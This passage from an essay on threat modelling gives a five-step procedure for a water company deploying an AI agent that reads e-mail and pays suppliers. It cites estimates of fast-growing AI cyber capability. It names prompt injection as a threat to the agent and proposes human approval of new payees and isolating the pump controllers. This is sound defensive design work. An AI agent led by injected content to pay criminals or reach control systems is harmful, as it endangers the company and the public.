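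AI mainly reduces the skilled labour an attack needs. It doesn't give a hobbyist an informant inside the company, a listening post or the power to search a building. A designer should therefore assume more skill in anyone who can attack over the internet, but can still assume that physical attacks will come only from attackers with the means to carry them out.

It is hard to say how much more skill to assume. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cites a November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 AISI revised this to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded even that trend. Over two years, the slower rate gives an eightfold increase and the faster one about 34-fold. A cipher designer could cover that difference against brute-force search by adding about two key bits, but the designer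 of an AI safeguard has no such adjustment.

### A procedure for choosing

A designer can combine the economic and worst-case rules. Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to read its e-mail, pay suppliers and schedule repairs.

1. **List the losses.** The agent might pay a criminal or reveal customers' data, and an intruder who reached the pumps could cut off a city's water. The company can estimate payment fraud from past cases and limit its spending accordingly. Most of the harm from a water failure would fall on the public, and nobody has a good probability for it, so the company should use the worst-case rule there.

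2. **Name the attackers who would gain.** Criminals want money, while a hostile state might want to disrupt the city. The company should record what access and resources each has. It shouldn't rely on any of them lacking technical skill, since they may be able to get it from a model.

3. **Fix how long the protection must last.** The company might replace the agent every year but keep its pump controllers for 20. No forecast of AI progress is reliable for that long, so the pumps need a protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The company could leave the agent with no connection to the controllers and use a one-way link to send readings out.

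4. **Add a margin.** For encryption, the company can buy a very large one by choosing 256-bit keys and a hybrid key exchange. It can't buy a comparable margin against prompt injection, so it should limit the damage, for example by having a person approve payments to new accounts. It should also record which attack each measure is meant to stop, test the system with and without it, and consider dropping costly measures that make no difference.

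5. **State who is excluded.** The company might decide that it can't stop a state that recruits several of its engineers. It should tell the government, which may be able to help with vetting. David Basin and Srdjan Capkun, quoted in the lecture slides *Reflections on security by design*, argue that people can judge a system's security only against a description of the attacker's capabilities. The company should settle its exclusions before it has a launch date to meet. Anthropic widened its own exclusions about a week before a release, which left outsiders little time to object.
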